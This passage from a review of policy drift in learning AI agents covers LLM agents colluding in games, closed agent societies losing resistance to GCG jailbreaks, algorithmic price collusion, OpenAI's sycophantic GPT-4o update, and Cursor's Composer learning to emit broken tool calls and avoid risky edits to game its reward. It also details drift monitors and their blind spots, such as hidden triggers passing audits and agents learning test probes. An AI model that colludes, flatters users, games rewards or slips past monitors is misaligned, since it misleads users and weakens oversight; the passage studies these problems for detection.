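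Han and colleagues had eight Qwen3-8B agents play three rounds of the collusion game described earlier. After each round, every agent saw all the others' choices and its own payoff. They varied the number of agents needed for collusion, and again compared an untrained model with versions trained not to collude.

When four agents were needed for collusion to succeed, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion rose over the next two rounds, as it did when only two agents were needed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts tended to fail and collusion declined, often to almost nothing by the third round. The same kind of shared history can therefore lead peers to stabilise behaviour or corrupt it, depending on whether it contains failures or successes.

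The researchers also varied the reward for successful collusion relative to the loss from a failed attempt. This had less effect than the number of agents needed. When six were needed, for example, collusion rose among the untrained agents only at the highest reward.

A single success was often enough to make a group collude more. When collusion succeeded in the first round, more than 75% of agents usually colluded in the second, and often more than 90%. When collusion required four agents, all the GRPO agents colluded in the second round. These figures probably come from few games. The first-round rates equal 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, which would fit one game in each of the study's seven settings. If there was only one game per setting, the 20 GRPO agents who colluded could have made at most five games succeed.

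Selection is also a problem. The first-round successes came from games in which many agents already favoured colluding, perhaps because of how the setting was worded. Many of these agents might have colluded again whatever the others did. An experiment could isolate the effect of the shared history by giving agents in the same setting invented records, half showing a success and half a failure.

Reward may explain less here than in the taxi example. The earlier tipping calculation assumed that only agents who join share in a success, but in the sample prompt a success multiplies every agent's capital by 1.2, whether or not it joined. With four agents needed, joining helps an agent only if exactly three others join. If more join, it gets the same gain by staying out, without the risk. In one game that Han and colleagues describe, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and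 all eight in the third. If the same payoffs applied, the last three had nothing to gain by following. Their recorded reasoning refers to what the others had done, so imitation explains their choice better than profit does.

It is less clear that they were imitating anything wrong. In the sample prompt, colluding means investing in a shared pool, and in the detailed game it means sharing information. No rule forbids either, and many people would call both cooperation. The trained versions had merely learned to prefer the other option. Three rounds are also too few to show whether a group would stay at its new level. The agents all ran on one small model, so they may have moved together partly because they reason alike.

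The experiment suggests that sellers' agents in a market may converge quickly on whatever worked in the first few rounds if they can see each other's choices and results. It also suggests that lowering the initial rate of collusion through training helps mainly by making collusion less likely to succeed early.

### Closed agent societies

Wang and colleagues ran longer experiments to support their theorem that isolated agent societies lose their safety. They built two systems from Qwen3-8B agents and ran each for 20 rounds without human correction. In the first, the agents learned by reinforcement, which changes their weights. One agent wrote questions, another learned to answer them, and the results also trained the questioner. In the second, the agents learned through memory. In each round, one agent discussed a topic with all the others, and the system stored a summary for later use.

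After every round, the researchers measured resistance to attack with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, combined with GCG, an established method for getting around a model's refusals. A judge scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions.

In the reinforcement system, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the share of successful attacks increased steadily, and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stored summaries spread factual errors from one agent to the rest and reinforced them. This explanation is plausible and resembles the way one misleading note changed the service agent, but they didn't trace individual errors through the memory.

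A starting score of 3.6 means that the attacks already worked well before the agents had learned anything, so the test measures how much worse an already weak defence became. The test contains no harmful requests without an attack. An agent could therefore become more vulnerable to these attacks and still refuse harmful requests made plainly as reliably as before.

The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to isolation without a comparison to support it. They describe neither an otherwise identical society that received human corrections nor a single agent that learned for equally long. Zhao and colleagues saw safety fall in agents that worked alone, and the self-training models described in the previous section lost safety without interacting with other agents. The decline could therefore come from repeated learning on tasks that never call for a refusal, whether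 or not other agents take part.

The experiment also tests the theorem only loosely, because the theorem assumes that agents update their weights by imitating samples of their own output, whereas one of the two systems learned from rewards and the other stored summaries. To test the role of isolation, the researchers could run the memory system twice from the same starting point and, in one run, let a person correct a few summaries in each round. A third run, in which a single agent summarised only its own work, would show whether the other agents matter.

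## Observations of deployed systems

Outside researchers can rarely run controlled tests on a deployed system. What they can learn about policy drift from a case depends on which part of the system changed, what signal drove the change, which other agents were adapting, and whether anyone observed the cause or only inferred it.

### Simulated sellers that keep prices high

Pricing software is the best-studied example of deployed agents that may adapt to one another. The worry about it comes largely from simulations. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn. After charging price a in situation s, a seller updates its estimate:

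Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit just made, γ is the discount factor and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The last term is the highest estimate for any price in the next situation, s′. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) summarises simulations in which sellers settled on prices and profits above the competitive level and punished rivals that cut their prices. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a week when both charge a high price and 2 when both charge a low one, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns 8. If the rival responds to a cut with two weeks of low prices, the undercutter earns 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 over three weeks, less than the 15 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

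Prices can also stay high without punishment. Suppose a seller last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, so its estimate for that price is 2. The high price now earns 5, so once the seller stops experimenting, it keeps that price and never discovers that undercutting would earn 8. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices without communicating, and warns that tests that look for punishment can miss this. It also cites simulations by John Asker and colleagues in which the outcome depended on the learning rule. Sellers that updated their estimates only for prices they had charged kept prices near the monopoly level, while sellers that also calculated what other prices would have earned priced competitively.

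These sellers learned from scratch, so the simulations show where co-adaptation can lead but not how far an approved policy would move. The choice of algorithm also limits what the simulations show. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most such experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that real sellers widely use it.

### German petrol stations

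Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect in Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change and pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They used a statistical test to find the week of the sharpest shift in each measure, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its three shifts fell within four weeks of each other.

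Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They then estimated the change in margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

The estimates moved as the paper developed. The 2020 version had a smaller figure for markets in which both of two rivals adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, summarise a later version that used four markers, including reactions to oil prices and local weather:

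| Version | Stations classed as adopters | Average change in an adopter's margin | Change where all rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | +9% | +28% (two stations) |
| 2021 | 30% | +9% | +38% (two stations) |
| 2023 summary | 20% | +15% | almost +40% (two or three stations) |

The 2020 and 2021 versions found no change in the market's average margin where only one of two rivals adopted. The version published in 2024 likewise reports that margins in markets of two or three stations rose only if every station adopted.

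Inferring adoption from prices weakens these results because some labels will be wrong. If 80% of the stations classed as adopters had adopted, and the errors were independent, both labels would be right in only 64% of the two-station markets classed as fully adopted. Such random errors would usually make the estimated effect too small.

Systematic errors could make the estimated rise in margins too large. The markers of adoption are pricing habits, so a brand that told its stations to change prices more often and charge more would look like an adopter with rising margins, even if it had bought no software. Using the brand's adoption share doesn't solve this, because the researchers inferred that share from the same breaks. A brand-wide order to charge more should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, but the 2021 version found no significant rise there, which is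 some evidence against this explanation.

The best evidence that the software learned is the timing. Margins began to rise only about a year after both rivals had adopted. Over the same period, stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. One would expect this pattern if the programs had gradually learned that undercutting doesn't pay. But a vendor could have released a new version during that year, and then the change would have come from its programmers. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that nobody observed which algorithm each station used, so both the adoption and the learning are inferred.

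### Fuel in Brazil and rents in the United States

*Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a study by economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, of petrol stations that used software from the company Aprix. The economists knew which stations were clients but not when each had started, so they used early 2020 as the start date for all of them. Compared with other stations in the same municipality, clients' prices rose by an extra 0.5% to 0.8% for petrol and 0.7% to 1.1% for ethanol.

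Small price rises like these can mean large changes in margin. In the 2021 German estimates, a price rise of 0.6 cents a litre came with a 9% rise in margins. The Brazilian figures may be too low, because nearby stations compete. If a client raises its price and its neighbour follows, the gap between them shrinks even though both charge more.

CADE's economists warned that the difference didn't establish causation. Station managers also had to approve each recommended price, so any change came from the software and the manager together. The case ended in April 2026 with a settlement and no ruling on collusion. Aprix gave CADE its source code, which can reveal how the program learns. CADE would also need the versions that ran in earlier years, including what they had learned by then, to find out whether the program's policy had drifted.

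For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim collected records by hand of which American apartment managers used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Adopters' rents responded more to the market than other managers' rents, so they were lower in downturns and higher in recoveries. Using a model of rental demand, they found that the data fitted better if managers using the same software maximised their joint profit than if each maximised its own. They estimated the resulting extra markup at $25 a month per apartment.

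Even if that estimate is right, co-adaptation may not be the cause. The managers shared a vendor, so one program may have coordinated their prices without several agents learning from one another. The vendor may also have improved every client's forecasts by pooling their data. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that shared information can change rents without collusion, and try to separate the two effects.

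### A chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

An AI company knows what it updated, whereas economists have to infer what changed inside pricing software. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

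The update changed the weights through further training, which included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it added that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

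An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the candid answer wins 0.92 to 0.74. The candid answer still wins after one change shifts the weights to 0.68 and 0.32. After three such changes, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56, and the flattering answer wins 0.81 to 0.78.

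If OpenAI's explanation is right, this was more a conflict between rewards than forgetting, so replaying old examples would have helped only if they had carried enough weight to offset the new reward.

OpenAI describes the restored version's responses as more balanced, which is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy. The evidence about which part of the update was responsible is much weaker, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test in which it removed one change at a time. It also gives no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so readers cannot check the size of the change.

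The company's checks before release had mostly looked good, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and the results were favourable. But one measure in that test was the thumbs-up rating, which the update had trained the model to earn, so that measure couldn't reveal a problem with the reward.

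Users may have been adapting too. OpenAI says, for example, that requests for personal advice had become much more common over the previous year, but it doesn't separate out the effect of such changes. Changes in user behavior can't explain a shift that appeared within a few days and disappeared when the old version came back, but they may have made the same fault more harmful.

### A coding assistant that trains on its users

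OpenAI releases an update every few months, while Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained its assistant Composer almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process, which AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) discussed that March. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version.
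2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Test the new version on a set of benchmarks and release it if it has not become significantly worse.

A cycle takes about five hours, so there could be as many as 144 versions in a month. The short cycle also keeps the training data nearly on-policy, which tended to reduce forgetting in the experiments described earlier. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Because both groups used the product at the same time, a general change in how people write requests can't easily explain the difference.

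Jackson and colleagues report two faults in Composer, one of which involved tool calls, the instructions it writes to other programs to read files or run commands. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Ordinary training is enough to explain this, although the researchers describe it as deliberate. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model fails 70% of its valid attempts at a certain kind of task. Those attempts average −0.4, so training in its simplest form makes them less likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, broken calls become more likely even though nothing rewards them. The researchers fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

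The other fault made Composer edit code less often. Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer changed, and asking the user a question carried no penalty, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which they say stabilised the behaviour.

These are unusually clear examples of policy drift in a deployed agent because the weights changed, the training signal came from users, and the researchers could identify and correct the flaw in the reward. The cause is therefore better established than in the GPT-4o case, though the only evidence is the company's own account. Cursor could also report only the faults it found. Broken tool calls and a falling edit rate show up in logs within days, but if Composer had started writing less secure code, users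 might have kept the edits, and the reward would have risen.

### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seems suited to observing co-adaptation because agents there read and answer one another's posts. However, they may have little opportunity to learn from replies. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. The agents produced forms of government, economies and organised religion within three to five days, but only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, and the paper classed 88.8% of comments as shallow.

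Wang and colleagues used Moltbook as their main real-world evidence that isolated agent societies lose their safety. They present one thread for each kind of failure. Their example of what they call safety drift is a thread about destroying human civilisation, in which some agents expressed doubts at first, while later ones went along with the idea and added details. But the thread could have become more extreme without any agent changing, because agents that like a proposal may be more likely to reply to it. Showing drift would require following the same agents over time, or giving the thread to new copies of them to see whether they responded differently.

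Another thread fits Wang and colleagues' interpretation even less well. An agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others replied with jokes but also warned against using the key and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues treat this as collusion, although a careful assistant should give the same advice. In a third thread, an agent repeated the same irrelevant compliment several times. They attribute the repetition to a collapse of communication, but a simple script with one stock reply would produce the same posts.

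It is also unclear which posts came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having over two million registered agents and no human users in the loop, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that early reports implied weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

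Genuine agents can change their behaviour without learning from their peers. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that an agent's posts depend mostly on its persona file, which describes its character, and little on social feedback. The owner can edit this file, and some agents can edit their own. An agent that rewrites its persona has changed its policy, but an outsider who sees only the posts can't tell who made the edit.

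Studies that follow Moltbook over time differ on how much it changes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites reports that agents drift away from their assigned roles and towards the kinds of content that others upvote. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) describes earlier work that found rapid stabilisation and little progressive adaptation. According to that work, agents may also seem to influence one another when they are responding to the same events. This evidence shows that agents on Moltbook can produce alarming conversations, but it does not establish that interacting with other agents made them less safe.

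METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many OpenAI agents under test had coordinated through a shared message board. This is not evidence of weight drift, because the investigation covered the agents' conduct over a few days and not how later training changed them.

### What the field evidence lacks

The companies that update their own models have most of the records needed to study drift, and outside researchers have few of them:

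| System | Record of versions | Same tests for each version | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | None available | None | Stations that seemed not to adopt |
| Brazilian petrol stations | Source code, held by the regulator | None reported | Other stations in the same municipality |
| GPT-4o | Held by OpenAI | Yes, but none for sycophancy | Users who kept the old version |
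| Composer | Held by Cursor | Yes, mainly for coding ability | Users in an A/B test |
| Moltbook | None for most agents | None | None |

If the German stations had logged every software release, researchers could have checked whether margins rose between releases, which would suggest that the software kept learning, or jumped when a new version replaced the old one.

Fixed probes, which give every version of an agent the same test situations, would distinguish a change in policy from a change in circumstances. For example, testing last year's and this year's versions of a pricing program on the same set of rival prices would show whether the program had learned to charge more or was only responding to rivals' higher prices. Nobody has published such a test for the German or Brazilian software.

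Comparison groups are hardest to arrange when agents adapt to one another, because the agent being studied can change the behaviour of the group it is compared with. This can happen between two petrol stations on the same road or two agents on the same forum. A useful comparison would need whole markets or forums that have no contact with each other, with learning switched on in some and off in the rest.

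## Detecting drift

A company that runs its own learning agent can save every version, test them all in the same situations and watch the agent at work. Each signal reveals some causes of drift and misses others:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as sellers' messages and steel prices | New tactics and new market conditions | Forgetting, because the agent can change while its inputs stay the same |
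| Outcomes, such as savings per deal | Any change that costs money | A broken constraint that costs nothing or increases profit |
| Actions on a fixed probe set | A change in the policy, including forgetting | Situations that the set leaves out, including new tactics |
| Internal activations | Changes inside the network, possibly before its actions change | Whether those changes matter |
| Partners' behaviour | Adaptation by other agents | What the agent has learned or forgotten in response |

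The probe set is the only signal in the table that measures policy drift directly, because every version faces the same situations.

An agent's policy can change without affecting its live results. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of a lending agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but for different reasons, so a test of the approval rate would miss the change. The paper suggests tracking the agent's written reasoning as well, as a warning sign rather than as proof of how the agent decides. Probes could also reveal the change if they included applications for which the old and new reasons lead to different decisions.

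For probes, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or referring the matter to a person. This comparison shows which requests someone should inspect, but it misses changes in the content of answers. It can also miss slow drift. If another 1% of the probes switch from being refused to being answered each month, every monthly comparison shows only a 1% change, but after a year the agent differs from the reference policy on 12% of the probes. The company should therefore also compare each version with the reference policy.

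### How many probes a test needs

Suppose the purchasing agent's reference policy leaks the reserve price on 2% of probes, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The usual approximation for the number of probes is

n = [1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the formula gives (0.230 + 0.183)² / 0.0009, or about 190 probes.

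Because the number of leaks must be whole, the actual error rates differ slightly from the targets. With 190 probes, the company would raise the alarm at eight or more leaks. An unchanged agent would trigger the alarm 3.8% of the time, and an agent that leaks on 5% of probes would trigger it 74% of the time.

Rarer failures require far more probes. Detecting a threefold rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 2,400, because even at the higher rate the agent would leak only about seven times in that many probes.

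The formula also treats the old rate as known exactly. If the company has to estimate it by testing the reference policy equally often, the first example needs about 460 probes for each version. The probes must also be reasonably independent. Ten questions in 19 wordings each make 190 probes, but an agent that leaks on one wording of a question will probably leak on others. If the correlation between wordings of the same question is 0.3, the 190 probes give about as much information on questions of this kind as 30 independent ones.

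### Tests that run all year

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate works well when run once, but if the company runs it every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence across probes.

One kind, the always-valid test, works like a series of bets that the agent has changed. In the first example, the company starts with an imaginary $1. Each leak multiplies this stake by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each safe reply multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the true leak rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair. By a standard theorem, the stake then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the test runs. The company can therefore check after every probe and raise the alarm at $20. If the agent leaks at 5% from the start, the stake takes about 200 probes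 on average to reach $20.

The bets lose money while the agent behaves well. After six months of 190 safe-as-before probes a week, the stake would be so small that a rise to 5% would take about 3,900 further probes to detect. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. It keeps a score S, which starts at 0, and updates it after each probe:

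1. After a leak, add ln 2.5, or 0.916.
2. After a safe reply, subtract 0.031.
3. If the score is below 0, reset it to 0.
4. If the score has reached 4.5, raise the alarm.

Five leaks almost in a row would trigger the alarm, and so would eight leaks spread over about 95 probes. An unchanged agent would cause a false alarm about once in 10,000 probes, or roughly once a year at 190 probes a week. If the leak rate jumps to 5%, the alarm comes after about 235 probes on average. The weekly test with a threshold of eight leaks would take slightly longer, about 257 probes, and cause about twice as many false alarms.

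*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general guarantee for tests of this kind. In this example, it ensures only that false alarms are at least 90 probes apart on average, so a company that relied on it alone would set the threshold much too high. The company would detect drift sooner if it calculated or simulated the false-alarm rate for its own agent.

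CUSUM works best on a change of about the size it was designed for. If the leak rate rises only to 3.3%, the score has no upward trend, and the alarm takes roughly 850 probes. The choice of baseline also matters. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that, in groups of agents that learn, a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while one that moves with recent behaviour can miss slow drift. The limit on leaks doesn't need to change, so the company can keep that baseline fixed even if it lets the agent's bargaining style change.

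### Audits of language models

The tests above need the company to say in advance how large a rise it expects. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network learn how to bet instead. The auditor gives each prompt to both the reference model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1. If the ratings are b and b′, the stake is multiplied by

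(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The function φ is the network's current estimate of how the ratings have shifted, learned only from earlier prompts. The tolerance ε is the most change the auditor will accept, so ε = 0 means the auditor accepts no change.

The researchers removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test rated the toxicity of answers to up to 2,000 prompts. It detected almost 80% of even the least changed versions. When the researchers compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

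They also fine-tuned Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks. With a strict tolerance, the test flagged all five resulting models. One of them, trained partly on describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, produced more toxic answers than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. This is a good reason to audit behaviour that an update was not meant to affect.

The audit works for changes that show up across many prompts. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger. A purchasing agent that leaks only when a seller claims to be an auditor could pass the audit, unless the company wrote probes about auditors.

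### Detecting silent changes by a provider

A company that rents a model may need to know whether the provider has replaced it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests.

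On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, this method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing whole answers scored 0.670. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at one commercial model's prices. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities.

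*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text. It finds prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in its weights can make it always output the same one. Using five such prompts and three answers to each, the method had an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a model fine-tuned for a single step.

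Both teams also monitored commercial services. The first found 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months, but no provider confirmed any. The second flagged lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests to a different model. Since it is unknown whether most of the services actually changed, these counts don't give an error rate.

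Such tests are almost too sensitive for finding harmful drift. They react to new hardware as well as new weights and can't identify what changed. A company that fine-tunes its own agent every month would get an alarm every month. The tests are useful for finding out when a provider changed something, so that the company doesn't mistake a new model for something its agent learned. However, an honest provider may also alter settings such as the amount of randomness. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by looking for individual answers that would be odd for the claimed model under any normal settings, which helps when only some requests go to a substitute model.

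### Monitoring live work, activations and partners

Probes can't cover everything that happens in use. Zhou and colleagues built monitors that watch ordinary text and learn what kind of change to look for as they run. They tested the monitors on a medical note-writing program before and after a known update at a hospital's rheumatology department. Monitors that adapted raised the alarm substantially sooner than monitors with a fixed measure, at the same nominal false-alarm rate. The results from one adaptive monitor, which proposed yes-or-no questions about the text, also suggested the reason for the alarm, which was that doctors less often needed to restructure the notes or delete redundant material. Because the text included the doctors' edits, in general an alarm could mean that the doctors had changed rather than the program.

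A detector tuned on one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, to two other models, in conversations with and without deliberate drift. A CUSUM detector caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A simple threshold on a second measure caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. The paper tested drift within a conversation rather than policy drift, but the need to recalibrate applies to both.

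Monitoring internal activations might reveal drift earlier than monitoring actions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *RL's Razor*, changes in activations predicted forgetting much less well than changes in outputs did. Guo and colleagues found that an internal refusal signal still grew in models that had stopped refusing, so a monitor that checked only that signal could miss the failure. Asif and Amiri's measure of refusal drift looks more promising, but a company would need to measure how much it varies after harmless updates before choosing an alarm threshold.

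A reinforcement-learning agent can apply a change-point test such as CUSUM to its partners' moves. In the earlier deadline example, the seller went from bluffing 80% of the time to 30%. If the buyer later learns whether each deadline was genuine, a CUSUM for that change adds 1.25 after a genuine deadline and subtracts 0.98 after a bluff. With the same alarm level of 4.5, it would detect the switch after about eight deadlines. This is much faster than detecting a rise in leaks because the change is so large. If the change is sudden, the alarm could also supply the timing that methods such as elastic weight consolidation need.

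### The Agent Stability Index

Some monitors combine many signals into one number. The best-developed example for groups of language-model agents is the Agent Stability Index, which Abhishek Rath proposed in *Agent Drift*. It has 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning steps; match between predicted and actual accuracy |
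| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose; the order they use them in; the settings they give them |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; how closely agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people have to intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group and adds up the weighted averages. It covers rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it is below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

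The index's weights make it poor at detecting broken constraints. If all three boundary measures fell to 0 and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.80, too high to trigger an alarm. None of the measures directly counts broken constraints, so a purchasing agent could leak its reserve price and still score well if it kept its usual style and tools. The index is also calculated mostly from live work, so a new kind of task could lower it even if the agent's policy hadn't changed. The index may be more useful as a list of things to record than as a single alarm.

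The paper's main result is a 42% fall in task success among drifting agents in a simulation of 847 workflows. Success was 87.3% in workflows with an index above 0.85 and 50.6% in those with an index below 0.70, a difference of about 37 percentage points. Because the result follows from how Rath modelled the agents, it is not evidence of how much deployed agents deteriorate.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

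Suppose the purchasing agent's leak rate in live negotiations has risen from 2% to 12%. The agent may have changed, the sellers may have changed, or both. To find out, the company can run the reference version and the current version against both last year's sellers and today's. The results might be:

| Leak rate | Last year's sellers | Today's sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 2% | 4% |
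| Current agent | 5% | 12% |

In the first column, the agent's own change adds 3 points against the old sellers. In the first row, the sellers' change adds 2 points against the old agent. If the two effects add, the expected rate is 7%, and the remaining 5 points come from the combination, which is consistent with sellers having learned to exploit the agent's new weakness. If they multiply instead, the expected rate is 10%, because the agent's change multiplies the rate by 2.5 and the sellers' change doubles it, and only 2 points remain unexplained. Reliably detecting even the 5-point excess takes about 520 negotiations in each cell.

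Getting the sellers is harder. The company doesn't own their agents, and recorded messages stay the same whatever a different buyer says. The company could train simulated sellers on each year's records, but the test would then be only as good as the simulation.

The comparison also can't show why the agent changed. Its leak rate against the old sellers might have risen because it forgot to refuse or because it adapted to sellers who rewarded leaks. To tell these causes apart, the company could repeat the agent's training from the reference version with sellers that never adapt. If leaks increase anyway, the sellers' adaptation wasn't necessary for the increase. Saving several intermediate versions would also help, since Lee and colleagues found exploitation that depended on a whole sequence of policies.

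Evaluators should run each cell of the table with and without the agent's notes, to separate changes in memory from changes in weights. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, using trading agents that learn through notes and skills while their models stay fixed. They freeze the agent's memory at six points, test read-only copies on tasks the agent never learns from, and repeat the tests with the memory switched off.

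One method, SkillBoost, beat an agent that didn't learn by 1.60 points on tasks similar to those it trained on and by 0.54 on altered ones. It lost 1.24 points when the researchers switched off its memory. Another method, Reflection, gained 0.17 and 0.16 points but lost only 0.015 without its memory, so there is little evidence that its memory produced the gain. The opponents in these markets never learned, so the experiment doesn't test how agents adapt to each other.

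### When probes give false reassurance

Averages over probes can hide rare losses, just as average divergence can. Lin and colleagues also measured how much performance on an earlier skill fell after unrelated learning. An agent using one method, SkillOpt, lost 0.53 points more on average than the agent that didn't learn. In the worst 10% of cases, the difference was 5.20 points, so those cases account for almost all of the average difference.

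Testing constraints together can hide a large change in one of them. If a company tests 20 constraints together and the violation rate for one rises from 2% to 22%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 3%. Detecting that overall rise takes about 1,400 probes, or 70 per constraint, while 13 probes of the affected constraint would be enough to detect the change there. But testing each constraint separately creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round is 64%. To reduce that chance to about 5%, the company would need a stricter threshold for each test, and about 370 probes per constraint to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. Adding probes doesn't help detect drift in situations that nobody thought to include, such as a state the agent no longer visits.

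Probes can also leak into training. If the company logs its tests and later fine-tunes the agent on the logs, the agent may learn the right answers to those questions while forgetting to refuse the same requests when they are worded differently. A note-keeping agent can learn the answers without fine-tuning, by writing a note during the test. Testing a read-only copy and keeping the logs out of the training data prevent both problems. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of questions as well as the permanent set. If the agent does much better on the old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the company should suspect that it has learned the test.

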